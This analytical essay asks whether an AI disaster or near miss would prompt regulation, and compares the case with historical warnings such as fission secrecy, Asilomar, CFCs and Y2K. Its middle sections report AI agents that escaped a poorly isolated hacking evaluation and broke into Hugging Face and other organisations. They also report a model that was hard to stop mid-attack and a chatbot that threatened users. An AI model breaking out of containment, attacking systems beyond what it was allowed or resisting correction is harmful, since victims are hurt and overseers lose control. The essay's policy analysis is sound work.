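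People tend to think first of a pandemic that somebody starts with help from AI. The researchers consider it plausible, because AI can already help more people with dangerous biological work and the safeguards are imperfect. It would also be visceral, sudden and, for most people, unexpected. They are less sure about timing, because a severe pandemic could occupy governments for years while AI companies carried on almost as before, and the chance to pass a preventive law might disappear during the emergency.

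Attributing an outbreak to AI would be harder still. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza began. Even if they traced a new virus to its maker, they would have to show that AI had made an important contribution. An AI company's records might help, but the company might not have kept them or might prefer to stay quiet.

The backlash might also fail to slow the development of superintelligence. AI would probably help with the medical response, and its developers would say that the world needed better AI to deal with the next outbreak. A government determined to prevent a repeat would spend money on pandemic defences, which are useful but would not slow that development. The researchers do not grade events on whether a response is available, because that depends mostly on what people have prepared and much less on the kind of disaster.

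Almost any event looks unlikely to prompt action if it must meet eight criteria at once. If each criterion had an 80% chance of being met and they were independent, an event would meet all eight only 17% of the time. But they aren't independent. A worse disaster is more visceral and more likely to make people angry, so one very bad event could meet several criteria together. The researchers also leave open the possibility that several smaller incidents could achieve what none could alone.

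Not every criterion is strictly necessary, either. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the American invasion of Iraq as a precedent for a harsh response against a target that did not cause the triggering event. Iraq had not carried out the attacks of 11 September, but some officials already wanted to overthrow its government and used the attacks as an opportunity to do so. By analogy, a minor disaster involving a fairly weak AI could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government already wanted one. But the precedent also shows that the response people have ready may be a bad one.

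### What governments did after COVID-19

COVID-19 caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths and disrupted nearly everybody's life. Even so, governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic by stockpiling protective equipment, planning vaccine distribution, monitoring wastewater or cleaning the air in buildings.

If Anyone Builds It focuses on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or transmissible in order to study them. Some biosecurity experts had worried about laboratory accidents for years before 2020. COVID-19 then killed millions of people, and researchers could not agree whether such an accident had started the pandemic. Even a small chance that one had might seem reason enough to ban the riskiest experiments, which only a few laboratories perform. In August 2025 the research was continuing largely without restriction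 worldwide, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. The subject had also become more political, which may have made agreement harder than before the pandemic.

World Health Organization members did respond to COVID-19 by adopting a pandemic agreement, but only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. A five-year delay would be too long under several of the AI forecasts.

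COVID-19 is strong evidence that a sudden, visceral disaster can lead to little prevention. It is weaker evidence about the response to an AI accident whose cause everybody accepts. Nobody established that a laboratory caused the pandemic, so opponents of new rules could easily point to the dispute over its origin. They would lose that excuse if an AI company admitted that its own model had caused the harm.

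Even then, people might draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping with an attack, AI companies could say the model had been too stupid to see through the trick, and that the remedy was a more intelligent one. *If Anyone Builds It* also argues that AI companies are poorly placed to learn from accidents. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and redesign it. AI companies can train a model to misbehave less often, but they can't usually trace the behaviour to a faulty part. This seems right about a model's motives, but less true of the computer systems around it, where engineers can find and close gaps in the usual way.

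### Elmore's objection

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks it is callous to hope for a disaster. She also thinks it would not work, because an event can warn only people who already understand what it would mean.

She asks readers to imagine that an AI running hospital equipment decides that intensive-care patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand of them. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut, another might blame a faulty software update, and a dead patient's family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Some people might even debate whether the patients should have been on life support. The next such incident would seem less shocking because everyone would have heard of something like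 it before.

Elmore contrasts this with her own reaction to ChatGPT. She already knew why many linguists doubted that a machine could learn to converse, and roughly how engineers had trained this one. When she saw it hold a conversation, she concluded at once that AI beyond human level would arrive in her lifetime. Within months she had left her job and started the campaign. She says ChatGPT was a warning to her mostly because of the thinking she had done beforehand. She therefore wants campaigners to explain the general danger now, without tying it to one scenario, since the real event will probably look different.

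Near misses are especially easy to misread because the worst did not happen. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. Many people found this funny because the chatbot couldn't carry out its threats, though they could have taken it as an early sign of hostile AI. Microsoft adjusted the chatbot, and people tired of the joke. People who say they will worry about AI after a warning shot seldom specify what would count as one.

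Elmore's argument rests on a hypothetical disaster and one person's experience. That experience supports her view less than it seems to, because ChatGPT also surprised huge numbers of people who knew nothing about linguistics. People evidently don't need preparation to be surprised, though they probably need it to know how to respond. Her view is also hard to test, because one can explain any failure to react by saying that the public was not ready. A fairer test would compare how people with and without prior knowledge responded to the same event.

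### Whether leaders need a disaster

A long-time advocate of action on AI risk argued in August 2026 that the whole debate relies on the wrong comparisons. In most past disasters, politicians could wait to act because the danger threatened other people, but a single AI incident could kill everyone, including presidents and their families. Leaders who understood this would treat AI like a possible war with a rival power and would act without waiting for deaths. Job losses might also create the political will to stop AI, even if no model ever escaped human control.

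His best example is nuclear weapons. Governments recognised how destructive an atomic bomb would be before anybody had exploded one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, though they disagreed about the details.

The history also weakens his argument. Before the first nuclear explosion, American leaders responded to the danger by building the bomb, because they feared that Germany would build it first. Disarmament then failed, and an arms race followed. Fear for their own safety can therefore make leaders act early, but it may lead them to speed up development. President Trump's argument against slowing AI, that China would gain an advantage, follows the same reasoning.

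Leaders also have to believe the threat is real before they can fear it. Many of those who don't may be inattentive or misinformed, and campaigners may be able to correct that. But people often form such beliefs emotionally, and a warning about something that has never happened has little emotional force. If leaders do need something vivid, it might not have to be a real incident, because a realistic exercise or a film could also frighten them.

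### The Hugging Face incident

A real test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own.

Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) records a series of disclosures in the months after the attack. The table below lists the main political and company measures in chronological order, including some that began before July.

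| Date in 2026 | What happened | Connection with the incident |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April | Two House members introduce a bill combining more than 20 earlier AI proposals | None, it came first |
| 2 June | Trump signs an order on voluntary government access to new models | None, it came first |
| June | Draft appears of what becomes the FRONTIER Act, on oversight of leading AI developers | None at first, but its authors revise it later |
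| 23 July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Direct |
| 30 July | Anthropic says its models broke into three organisations during tests | Probable, given the timing |
| September | Senators negotiate a bipartisan AI safety bill | Mostly a response to a researcher's resignation |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development | Followed warnings by Anthropic employees |
| 26 September | OpenAI announces a pause in training its most advanced models | Indirect, after more misbehaviour came to light |
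| 28 September | OpenAI delays its GPT-6.1 Astra model | Indirect, because of that model's own behaviour |
| 29 September | Trump and six technology executives sign a voluntary accord | Unclear |
| 10 November | Two House members introduce a bill for mandatory government reviews | Unclear |
| 19 November | House members start an AI safety caucus | Direct |
| Early December | Campaigners call for a halt to frontier AI, and Congress still has no agreed bill | Part of wider concern |

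The Kill Switch Act is the clearest response. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's admission. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and defying an emergency order from the Department of Homeland Security could cost them up to $20 million a day.

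However, the bill would apparently not have covered the incident that prompted it. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in began during such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Congress had also been working on AI before July. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft, which would have overridden state AI rules for three years. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, was reworking it to keep the stricter state laws and expand incident reporting. The June executive order lets developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's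 *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the November bill as an attempt to make these reviews mandatory. Not all of this was a reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though the incident may have made stricter versions easier to propose.

LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to people close to the Senate negotiations, the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, largely motivated the bill. His resignation may thus have moved some senators more than the break-in did. Both events may have mattered, since a resignation over the danger of AI probably sounds more credible after an AI has attacked a company.

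The AI companies took their most costly steps two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. Ortutay (2026), in an earlier version of the Associated Press timeline, reports that OpenAI announced its September pause the day after disclosing that its agents had used American government websites in unexpected ways. OpenAI then delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. The break-in probably made OpenAI look harder for other problems, but it took these steps because of what it found later.

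Amodei, Altman, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord, but it is weaker than that list suggests. It relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors who would assess safety, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. The accord leaves room for later regulation, but Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

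In November, 26 members of the House formed the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) quotes its founders as saying that the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's disclosures had "underscored the need for Congress to better understand these risks". Seven of the 26 were Republicans, even though the Republican White House opposes regulation. The caucus also plans to bring experts and officials together quickly after an AI incident to work out its causes. It has no power to compel companies to act, but it could speed up the response to the next incident.

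By early December, Congress had still not agreed on the main ideas for a law. If it passed the Kill Switch Act by the end of the year and the department met the bill's 90-day deadline, the rules would be ready a little over eight months after OpenAI's admission. That would be fast, but it now looks optimistic. Democrats won both houses in November, but they take control only in January, and Trump can still veto their bills. Some states are passing their own AI laws and may move faster. Incoming committee chairs have promised investigations, which Lau and colleagues expect to cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents.

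Disclosure is a weak point because people outside the company can't begin to respond to an incident until they know about it. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health-statistics portal on 18 June, though it reached no personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made this public on 24 September, more than three months later, and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. After the Wall Street Journal asked about it, Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. The Hugging Face incident was therefore the first of its kind that year to become public, although others had happened earlier. A duty to report incidents would help reduce these delays, whether or not anybody regarded the incidents as warnings.

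### Three readings of the incident

Some people took the break-in as a real warning. Hugging Face said it matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting, in which an AI carries out an attack without a person directing each step. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon seemed shaken, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, and debated a slowdown with Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute. In the same post, Scott Alexander agreed with Irving that a coordinated global slowdown was possible. He estimated that removing any single company would slow AI by less than 10%, because its staff, money and computers would mostly go to rivals. On this view, the remedy is an agreement among companies or governments.

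A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI failed to secure its test. The company had asked the model to behave like a hacker, with reduced guardrails, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated but wasn't. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that cybersecurity experts thought the agent might never have got out without that weakness. On this account, OpenAI needs better containment, and the incident provides little evidence about whether AI has dangerous goals of its own.

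Later disclosures partly support this. Irregular, a testing company, ran the tests in which Google's model broke into other companies' systems and the one in which a Meta model did the same. Meta blamed a misconfiguration, which Irregular linked to a problem Anthropic had already disclosed. Several companies' incidents may therefore share a cause, so they are not fully independent evidence that AI models tend to escape.

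But a poor test environment does not explain everything the models did. Anthropic said in October that its Mythos 5 model had been "very difficult to shift" from an attack during a test that summer, even after the company told the model it was dealing with real people. Containment failures also matter because any plan to keep a more capable AI under control would depend on the same kind of engineering.

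Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher who spoke to Straight Arrow, was suspicious of how the companies told the story. He argued that OpenAI could avoid saying it had made a mistake with its own experiment by saying that the model "went rogue". That description also made the technology sound powerful and almost alive, which may impress customers and investors, and busy reporters were likely to repeat it. OpenAI also announced the incident as a partnership with Hugging Face, which made it look like a responsible company helping to solve a problem.

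This is a fair criticism of the language, but it does not explain the whole incident. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before it knew that OpenAI was involved, and a government and a newspaper helped reveal later cases. Any publicity OpenAI gained came with a bill to regulate it and a delayed product. The three readings are also compatible, since a company can fail to secure a test, learn something alarming about its model as a result, and then describe the episode in flattering terms.

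### Public opinion before and after

Americans were worried about AI long before July 2026. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a July 2023 survey in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development, 8% wanted to speed it up, and 86% thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours caution, commissioned the survey. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that in December 2025 eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years.

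Concern about AI was also rising before the incident. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported a March poll in which 55% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in less than a year.

After the incident, a September poll for the Associated Press found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In a Politico poll that month, 48% supported pausing AI development and 31% opposed it (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own, but very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United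 States had to develop it faster than China.

None of this shows that the Hugging Face incident changed many minds. The polls asked different questions, so the differences between their results don't measure a change in opinion. The September surveys also came after Coxon's resignation, and at least two came just after Amodei's call for slower development. To measure the effect of the break-in, pollsters would have had to ask the same question shortly before and after it.

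The closest thing to a repeated survey question covers three years. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups lived through the same three years, but only liberals became more worried. Elmore could say that liberals were quicker to understand the warning signs. A simpler explanation is that people take cues from their own politicians, and Trump opposes slowing AI.

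YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar divide, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious. CBS News found no close connection between party and views of AI, so the split may depend on the question asked. If the split grows, AI safety could become as partisan as gain-of-function research, and the next incident would persuade fewer people.

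Elections are one way to check whether people care enough to act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in one November exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. But the exit poll asked about AI and data centres together, and in the March poll, people who opposed a local data centre mainly mentioned electricity costs, water and noise, which have little to do with an AI escaping from a test.

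### How the incident scores

These grades for the Hugging Face incident involve some judgement, particularly for timing and backlash.

| Criterion | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | It happened |
| Timely | Probably | Most forecasts leave at least two years before advanced AI |
| Visceral | No | Nobody died and no public service stopped |
| Sudden | Partly | The first disclosure was a shock, but similar ones followed for months |
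| Unexpected | Partly | It surprised much of the public, though specialists had predicted it |
| Attributed to AI | Yes | OpenAI said its own agents did it |
| Producing backlash | Partly | Support grew for new rules, but few people want to stop AI |
| Response available | Partly | Lawmakers had drafts ready but did not agree on them |

The break-in at Hugging Face most obviously fell short in visceral impact, because it disrupted ordinary life less than either of two earlier cyberattacks. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline. Drivers queued for petrol, prices jumped and the White House got involved, although the attackers had never touched the pipeline's controls. The hackers who cut electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015 carried out a more sophisticated attack, but few people outside the security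 field remember it.

The backlash was also more complicated than the new bills suggest. Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese AI model because guardrails stopped the leading American models from analysing the attack. One could reasonably conclude that defenders need more capable AI with fewer restrictions, which is nearly the opposite of what advocates of a pause want.

By these grades, the incident should have had very little effect, and it did not lead to anything close to a halt. Still, it led to a bill within two days and a new caucus within four months, and it probably encouraged the searches that uncovered other incidents. An event may prompt action without frightening the whole public if it reaches a few legislators and engineers who already know what to look for. Elmore would predict roughly this, although officials may also respond to security failures because they have dealt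 with them before.

Response availability is the easiest of the eight criteria to improve before the next incident. Lieu and Moran had some reason to exclude structured tests, since testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and a department that received a report of every case would learn little. But a rule could exempt behaviour that stays inside a test and still cover an AI that gets out of one. A drafter who had tried the wording on a few plausible incidents would probably have noticed the gap.

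## What earlier cases of advance notice show

The response to the Hugging Face break-in is only a few months old. Older warnings date back decades, so it is easier to tell whether anything people did beforehand was useful. Premise 4 depends on the answer, since early work can't be worth the effort if work done before a danger arrives never helps.

Sceptics doubt that early work on AI safety can succeed because the danger is unfamiliar and may be more than fifteen years off, few eminent scientists are worried, and nobody can easily tell whether the work is helping. Katja Grace, who later disputed Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms, wanted to know whether anyone had succeeded under such conditions before (Grace, 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*). She studied two well-known cases: the physicist Leo Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret, and a 1975 meeting of biologists at Asilomar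 in California.

### Szilard and the secret of fission

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed hopes of getting power from the atom as "the merest moonshine". The physics blog Backreaction (2011) defends the remark because Rutherford was talking about reactions set off by a beam of protons, a hopelessly inefficient way to produce energy. In the usual account, which Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data quotes, Leo Szilard thought of a better way on 12 September while crossing a street. His idea was that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and a large enough lump would sustain a chain reaction.

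Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He expected most people to think it was too early to act until it was too late.

Szilard's colleagues had good reasons to ignore him. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that the patent assumed a nuclear reaction nobody had observed. Szilard planned to start his search with iridium, which is far from uranium in the periodic table, and many of his other ideas were wrong. Wellerstein thinks the patent did little except keep Szilard interested in the subject.

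That interest mattered in January 1939, when Szilard heard that uranium atoms could split and saw at once that this might be the reaction he needed. Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, answered his request for secrecy with "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming it was real and taking precautions. People disagree about advanced AI in much the same way.

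The historian Spencer Weart shows in *Scientists with a secret* how close Szilard came to succeeding that spring. Under the plan, physicists would send their papers to journals to establish who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists, the editor of the main American journal and, despite his doubts, Niels Bohr all agreed.

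Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused. Szilard had written to him in February that a cable might follow, but the cable took almost two months to arrive. Joliot's team thought the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics department, and a mistaken press release had convinced the team that Americans had already published the main result. On 22 April the team published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

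A second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, went better. Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Columbia's George Pegram asked Fermi not to publish. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. That summer, a year and a half before the United States entered the war, Gregory Breit, a physicist on a National Research Council committee, persuaded journals to send papers on fission to his committee before publishing them.

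*New report* (2015), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, summarises Grace's findings on Szilard. She concluded that he probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons. Wellerstein told Grace that the letter Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt also changed little, since a British report in 1941 did more to start the American bomb project. Wellerstein thought the secrecy campaign had a more lasting effect, because it grew into the system that protected the bomb project.

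Szilard's early technical work was mostly misdirected, but his years of thinking about the danger required few resources and meant that at least one person recognised the warning sign immediately. His 1939 plan failed partly because it needed everyone's consent. Breit was better placed to ask for that consent and could point to the war in Europe to make his case.

### The biologists at Asilomar

In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. The next step was to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected, and Berg put the experiment on hold. A year later a new method made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists to stop some of these experiments until they had assessed the risks. In February 1975 the Asilomar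 conference proposed safety rules graded by risk. The official American guidelines that grew out of the conference date from July 1976, according to Quartz.

Everyone seems to have obeyed the moratorium, including scientists who disagreed with it. But the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Grace also found no sign that the organisers were preparing for anything fifteen years away, since they were worried about experiments they could already do. The new method had surprised the field, and she found no earlier, smaller research effort behind the response. Asilomar therefore shows that scientists can react quickly to an immediate danger, but not that they can prepare for a distant one.

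Berg later called the guidelines "remarkably effective". They improved laboratory practice at a time when newcomers from other fields were handling microbes carelessly, but it is much less clear whether they would have stopped a real disaster. The weakened bacteria that scientists developed as a precaution turned out to be hardier than expected.

Grace gives an example of how little even a good precaution might achieve. In it, dangerous organisms escape about once a month, and new procedures halve the chance. The procedures solve half the problem if the organism causes stomach aches, but if it would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. Likewise, making AI containment failures rarer is worth much less if a single failure would be catastrophic.

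The motives at Asilomar were mixed. Many scientists wanted to avoid outside regulation, and a law professor's talk on liability for injuries frightened them into agreeing on recommendations the next day. They also tended to think their own experiments were safer than other people's. Pollack admitted he would probably have found excuses too if his own work had been at stake.

*Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, found only six roughly comparable cases, including Szilard's and Asilomar. It concludes that such efforts are more likely when the field is small, the risk is obvious, and journals or other gatekeepers support them. The Asilomar biologists had all three advantages, and most depended on one government agency for funding. AI companies compete for customers and investors, so a voluntary moratorium would be harder to keep. Even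 in biology, voluntary restraint has since failed at least once. Scientists broadly agreed that nobody should yet alter human genes in ways that children would inherit, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had done so, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) recounts.

### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans and refrigerators. Nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone, but they predicted that sunlight high in the atmosphere would break CFCs apart and release chlorine, and that each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

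The easy measures came first. Many Americans stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, and the United States banned most of them in 1978, when pump sprays and other propellants were already available. Refrigerators were a harder problem, and international talks moved slowly. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts.

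Two months later British scientists reported that spring ozone levels above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than 30%. They had been measuring ozone there since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors.

In September 1987 twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to roughly halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the ozone loss over Antarctica. When they did, governments tightened the treaty, and in 1992 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 1996. Chlorine from these gases has been declining since the 1990s. Scientists expect ozone to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica in the 2060s.

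The ozone treaty is the clearest success of the five, but it came thirteen years after the first warning. The delay was tolerable because the damage built up gradually and the atmosphere could recover. If the ozone layer had collapsed within a year of the British measurements, the treaty would have come too late, even though it was agreed unusually quickly.

Cheap substitutes for CFCs helped, but their availability depended partly on policy. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when they looked likely again. It also came out in favour of international limits that year. A credible threat of regulation can therefore help push companies to develop the technology that makes compliance affordable.

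### The Year 2000 fault

Early programmers saved memory by writing the year with two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. *The Y2K scare*, by the economist John Quiggin (2005), reports that people who worked with computers had discussed the problem since the 1980s. Politicians paid little attention until the late 1990s, when it was too late for a cheap solution. President Clinton set up a council to coordinate repairs in February 1998, less than two years before a deadline that was never in doubt. The world spent as much as $500 billion on checking, repairing and replacing equipment.

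Very little went wrong on the night of the Y2K rollover. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that bus ticket machines jammed in two Australian cities and that a South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900. The newspaper gave most of the credit to the repair effort. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* points out that some of the failures, including satellites that stopped working for hours, would have been big news in any other week.

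Quiggin thinks most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Countries that had prepared would have had few problems whether the repairs had worked or the alarm had been false, so he looks at countries that hadn't prepared. Italy's official committee first met in February 1999, and its repairs covered only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid the country for five weeks, but Italy had hardly any more trouble than other countries.

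Quiggin's opponents have two main replies. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) says that countries such as Russia depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. Quiggin answers that this can't explain Italy, which had plenty of computers, and that countries with more old machines should have suffered more. Others say that late starters benefited from American work, and he asks why Australia could not have done the same.

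But a company in Milan could benefit from American repairs without doing any of its own, by buying software that its supplier had already corrected, so Italy's experience is a poor test of the whole effort. The comparison suggests that much of the extra checking in countries like Australia was unnecessary, but it is much less informative about what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. Scoop's *Rankin On Thursday* also claims that the Gambia, which had prepared little, suffered major problems, but one small country is weak evidence either way.

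A better comparison is within countries. Quiggin notes that small businesses and schools that had not prepared also reopened with few problems. The American council explained that firms had quickly fixed their faults without telling anyone, and that in surveys before the date more than 70% of companies had already experienced some. Quiggin replies that this is the policy he recommended, which was to repair most systems only when they failed. He makes an exception for a few critical systems. Waiting for a failure would be acceptable for a shop's accounts, but not for the automatic drips in which, according to the NZ Herald, a New Zealand hospital discovered faults.

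Quiggin also argues that people could have known this in 1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur that year, which implied nearly twice as many in 2000. No critical system was known to have failed in 1999, so by his reasoning there was no cause to expect such failures in 2000. He had said much the same before the date, so the argument isn't just hindsight. But repairs were going on throughout 1999, and a year without serious failures doesn't make the expected number for the next year exactly zero.

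Managers had little reason to agree with him. Someone who recommended waiting would get modest credit for saving money and a lot of blame if anything broke, while someone who recommended checking everything could always say afterwards that the checking had worked. An AI safety agency would have the same incentive to exaggerate its achievements.

Governments could have done more at the time to settle the argument over year-2000 repairs. Engineers could set the clock on an unrepaired copy of a system to 2000 and see what broke. If officials had collected and published those results, everyone could have seen which repairs mattered. Instead, Australia accounted for its programme in a 17-page report that did not compare costs with benefits. People who design safeguards for AI can gather this kind of evidence by also testing systems without the safeguards and recording the difference.

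### Searching for asteroids

In 1980 Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an asteroid impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. A NASA working group recommended a telescope survey in 1992, and two years later astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years, and it reached that goal a couple of years late.

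None of those asteroids is on course to hit the Earth within the next century. The survey reduced the estimated danger just by showing that most of the objects people feared would miss. Building shelters would have cost far more and wouldn't have shown whether an impact was coming.

Smaller objects remain a problem. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, but by 2025 astronomers had found less than half. In 2013 an object about 20 metres across exploded without warning above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured around 1,500 people. NASA did test a defence in 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid that circles a larger one and shortened its orbit by about half an hour.

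In February 2025 the estimated chance that a newly discovered asteroid would hit Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%, then fell almost to zero as new observations came in. Astronomers accepted each revision because, unlike AI forecasters, they agreed on how to calculate the odds.

### How the cases compare with AI

| Case | Known date? | Agreed mechanism? | Visible precursors? | Few actors? | Cheap substitutes? |
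|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | No | Not before 1939 | Hardly any before 1939 | Yes, a few laboratories | No |
| Recombinant DNA | Experiments could begin at once | No | No harmful ones | Yes, a small field | Partly, since safer methods let most work continue |
| Ozone | No | Largely, but not for the Antarctic loss until after the treaty | Yes, by 1985 | Yes, a few large manufacturers | Yes for sprays, later for most other uses |
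| Year 2000 | Yes, exactly | Yes | Yes, minor faults | No, but each could repair its own systems | Not needed, since systems could be repaired |
| Asteroids | Yes, once astronomers know the orbit | Yes | Yes, through telescopes | Yes, a few space agencies and observatories | Not needed, since nobody wants an impact |
| Advanced AI | No | No | Yes, but people dispute their meaning | A few leading companies, for now | Narrower AI for some uses |

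On most of these features, AI looks more like fission than ozone, which is discouraging because early action achieved the least on fission. But AI researchers already have working systems to study, whereas Szilard had almost nothing to study before 1939.

Having few actors doesn't guarantee agreement, either. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. Only two countries mattered, and both understood the danger, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb in 1949. By the time the International Atomic Energy Agency opened, Britain had one too. A few AI companies may find it easier to agree than thousands would, but only if they can check on each other.

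Organised action usually came late. It came five or six years after Szilard's idea, and it took thirteen years for an ozone treaty, well over a decade for the Year 2000 fault and eighteen years for the first large asteroid search. The biologists took only two or three years, but they were a small group and could stop their own experiments without asking anyone else. In the other cases, most of the delay was response delay.

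### Forgotten warnings

These five cases are famous, so they are not a fair sample. Suppose experts issue 100 serious warnings and 20 turn out to be right. If historians remember 15 of those 20 but only 5 of the 80 mistaken ones, three-quarters of the remembered warnings will have been right, although only a fifth of all the warnings were.

People can also remember a good warning as a false alarm, because early action removes some of the evidence that it was necessary. If governments had banned CFCs completely in 1975, the Antarctic ozone hole might never have formed, and Molina and Rowland might now have a reputation for scaremongering.

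AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for cases beyond the familiar examples. One researcher spent about half an hour on each of some twenty cases and scored each on its resemblance to early work on AI, not on whether it succeeded. None scored above Szilard's 7.24 out of 10. The Year 2000 bug scored 5.76 and Asilomar 5.70. The survey found no clear example of people tackling a severe and complex problem decades ahead without wider scientific support, experience with similar problems or feedback.

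The survey was quick and contains at least one error. It describes Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance as coming more than 20 years before the first documented penicillin-resistant bacteria, but London doctors were reporting resistant infections within about three years. AI Impacts also found its cases by searching the internet, asking people it knew and offering a bounty, so the list still consisted mostly of warnings that someone remembered.

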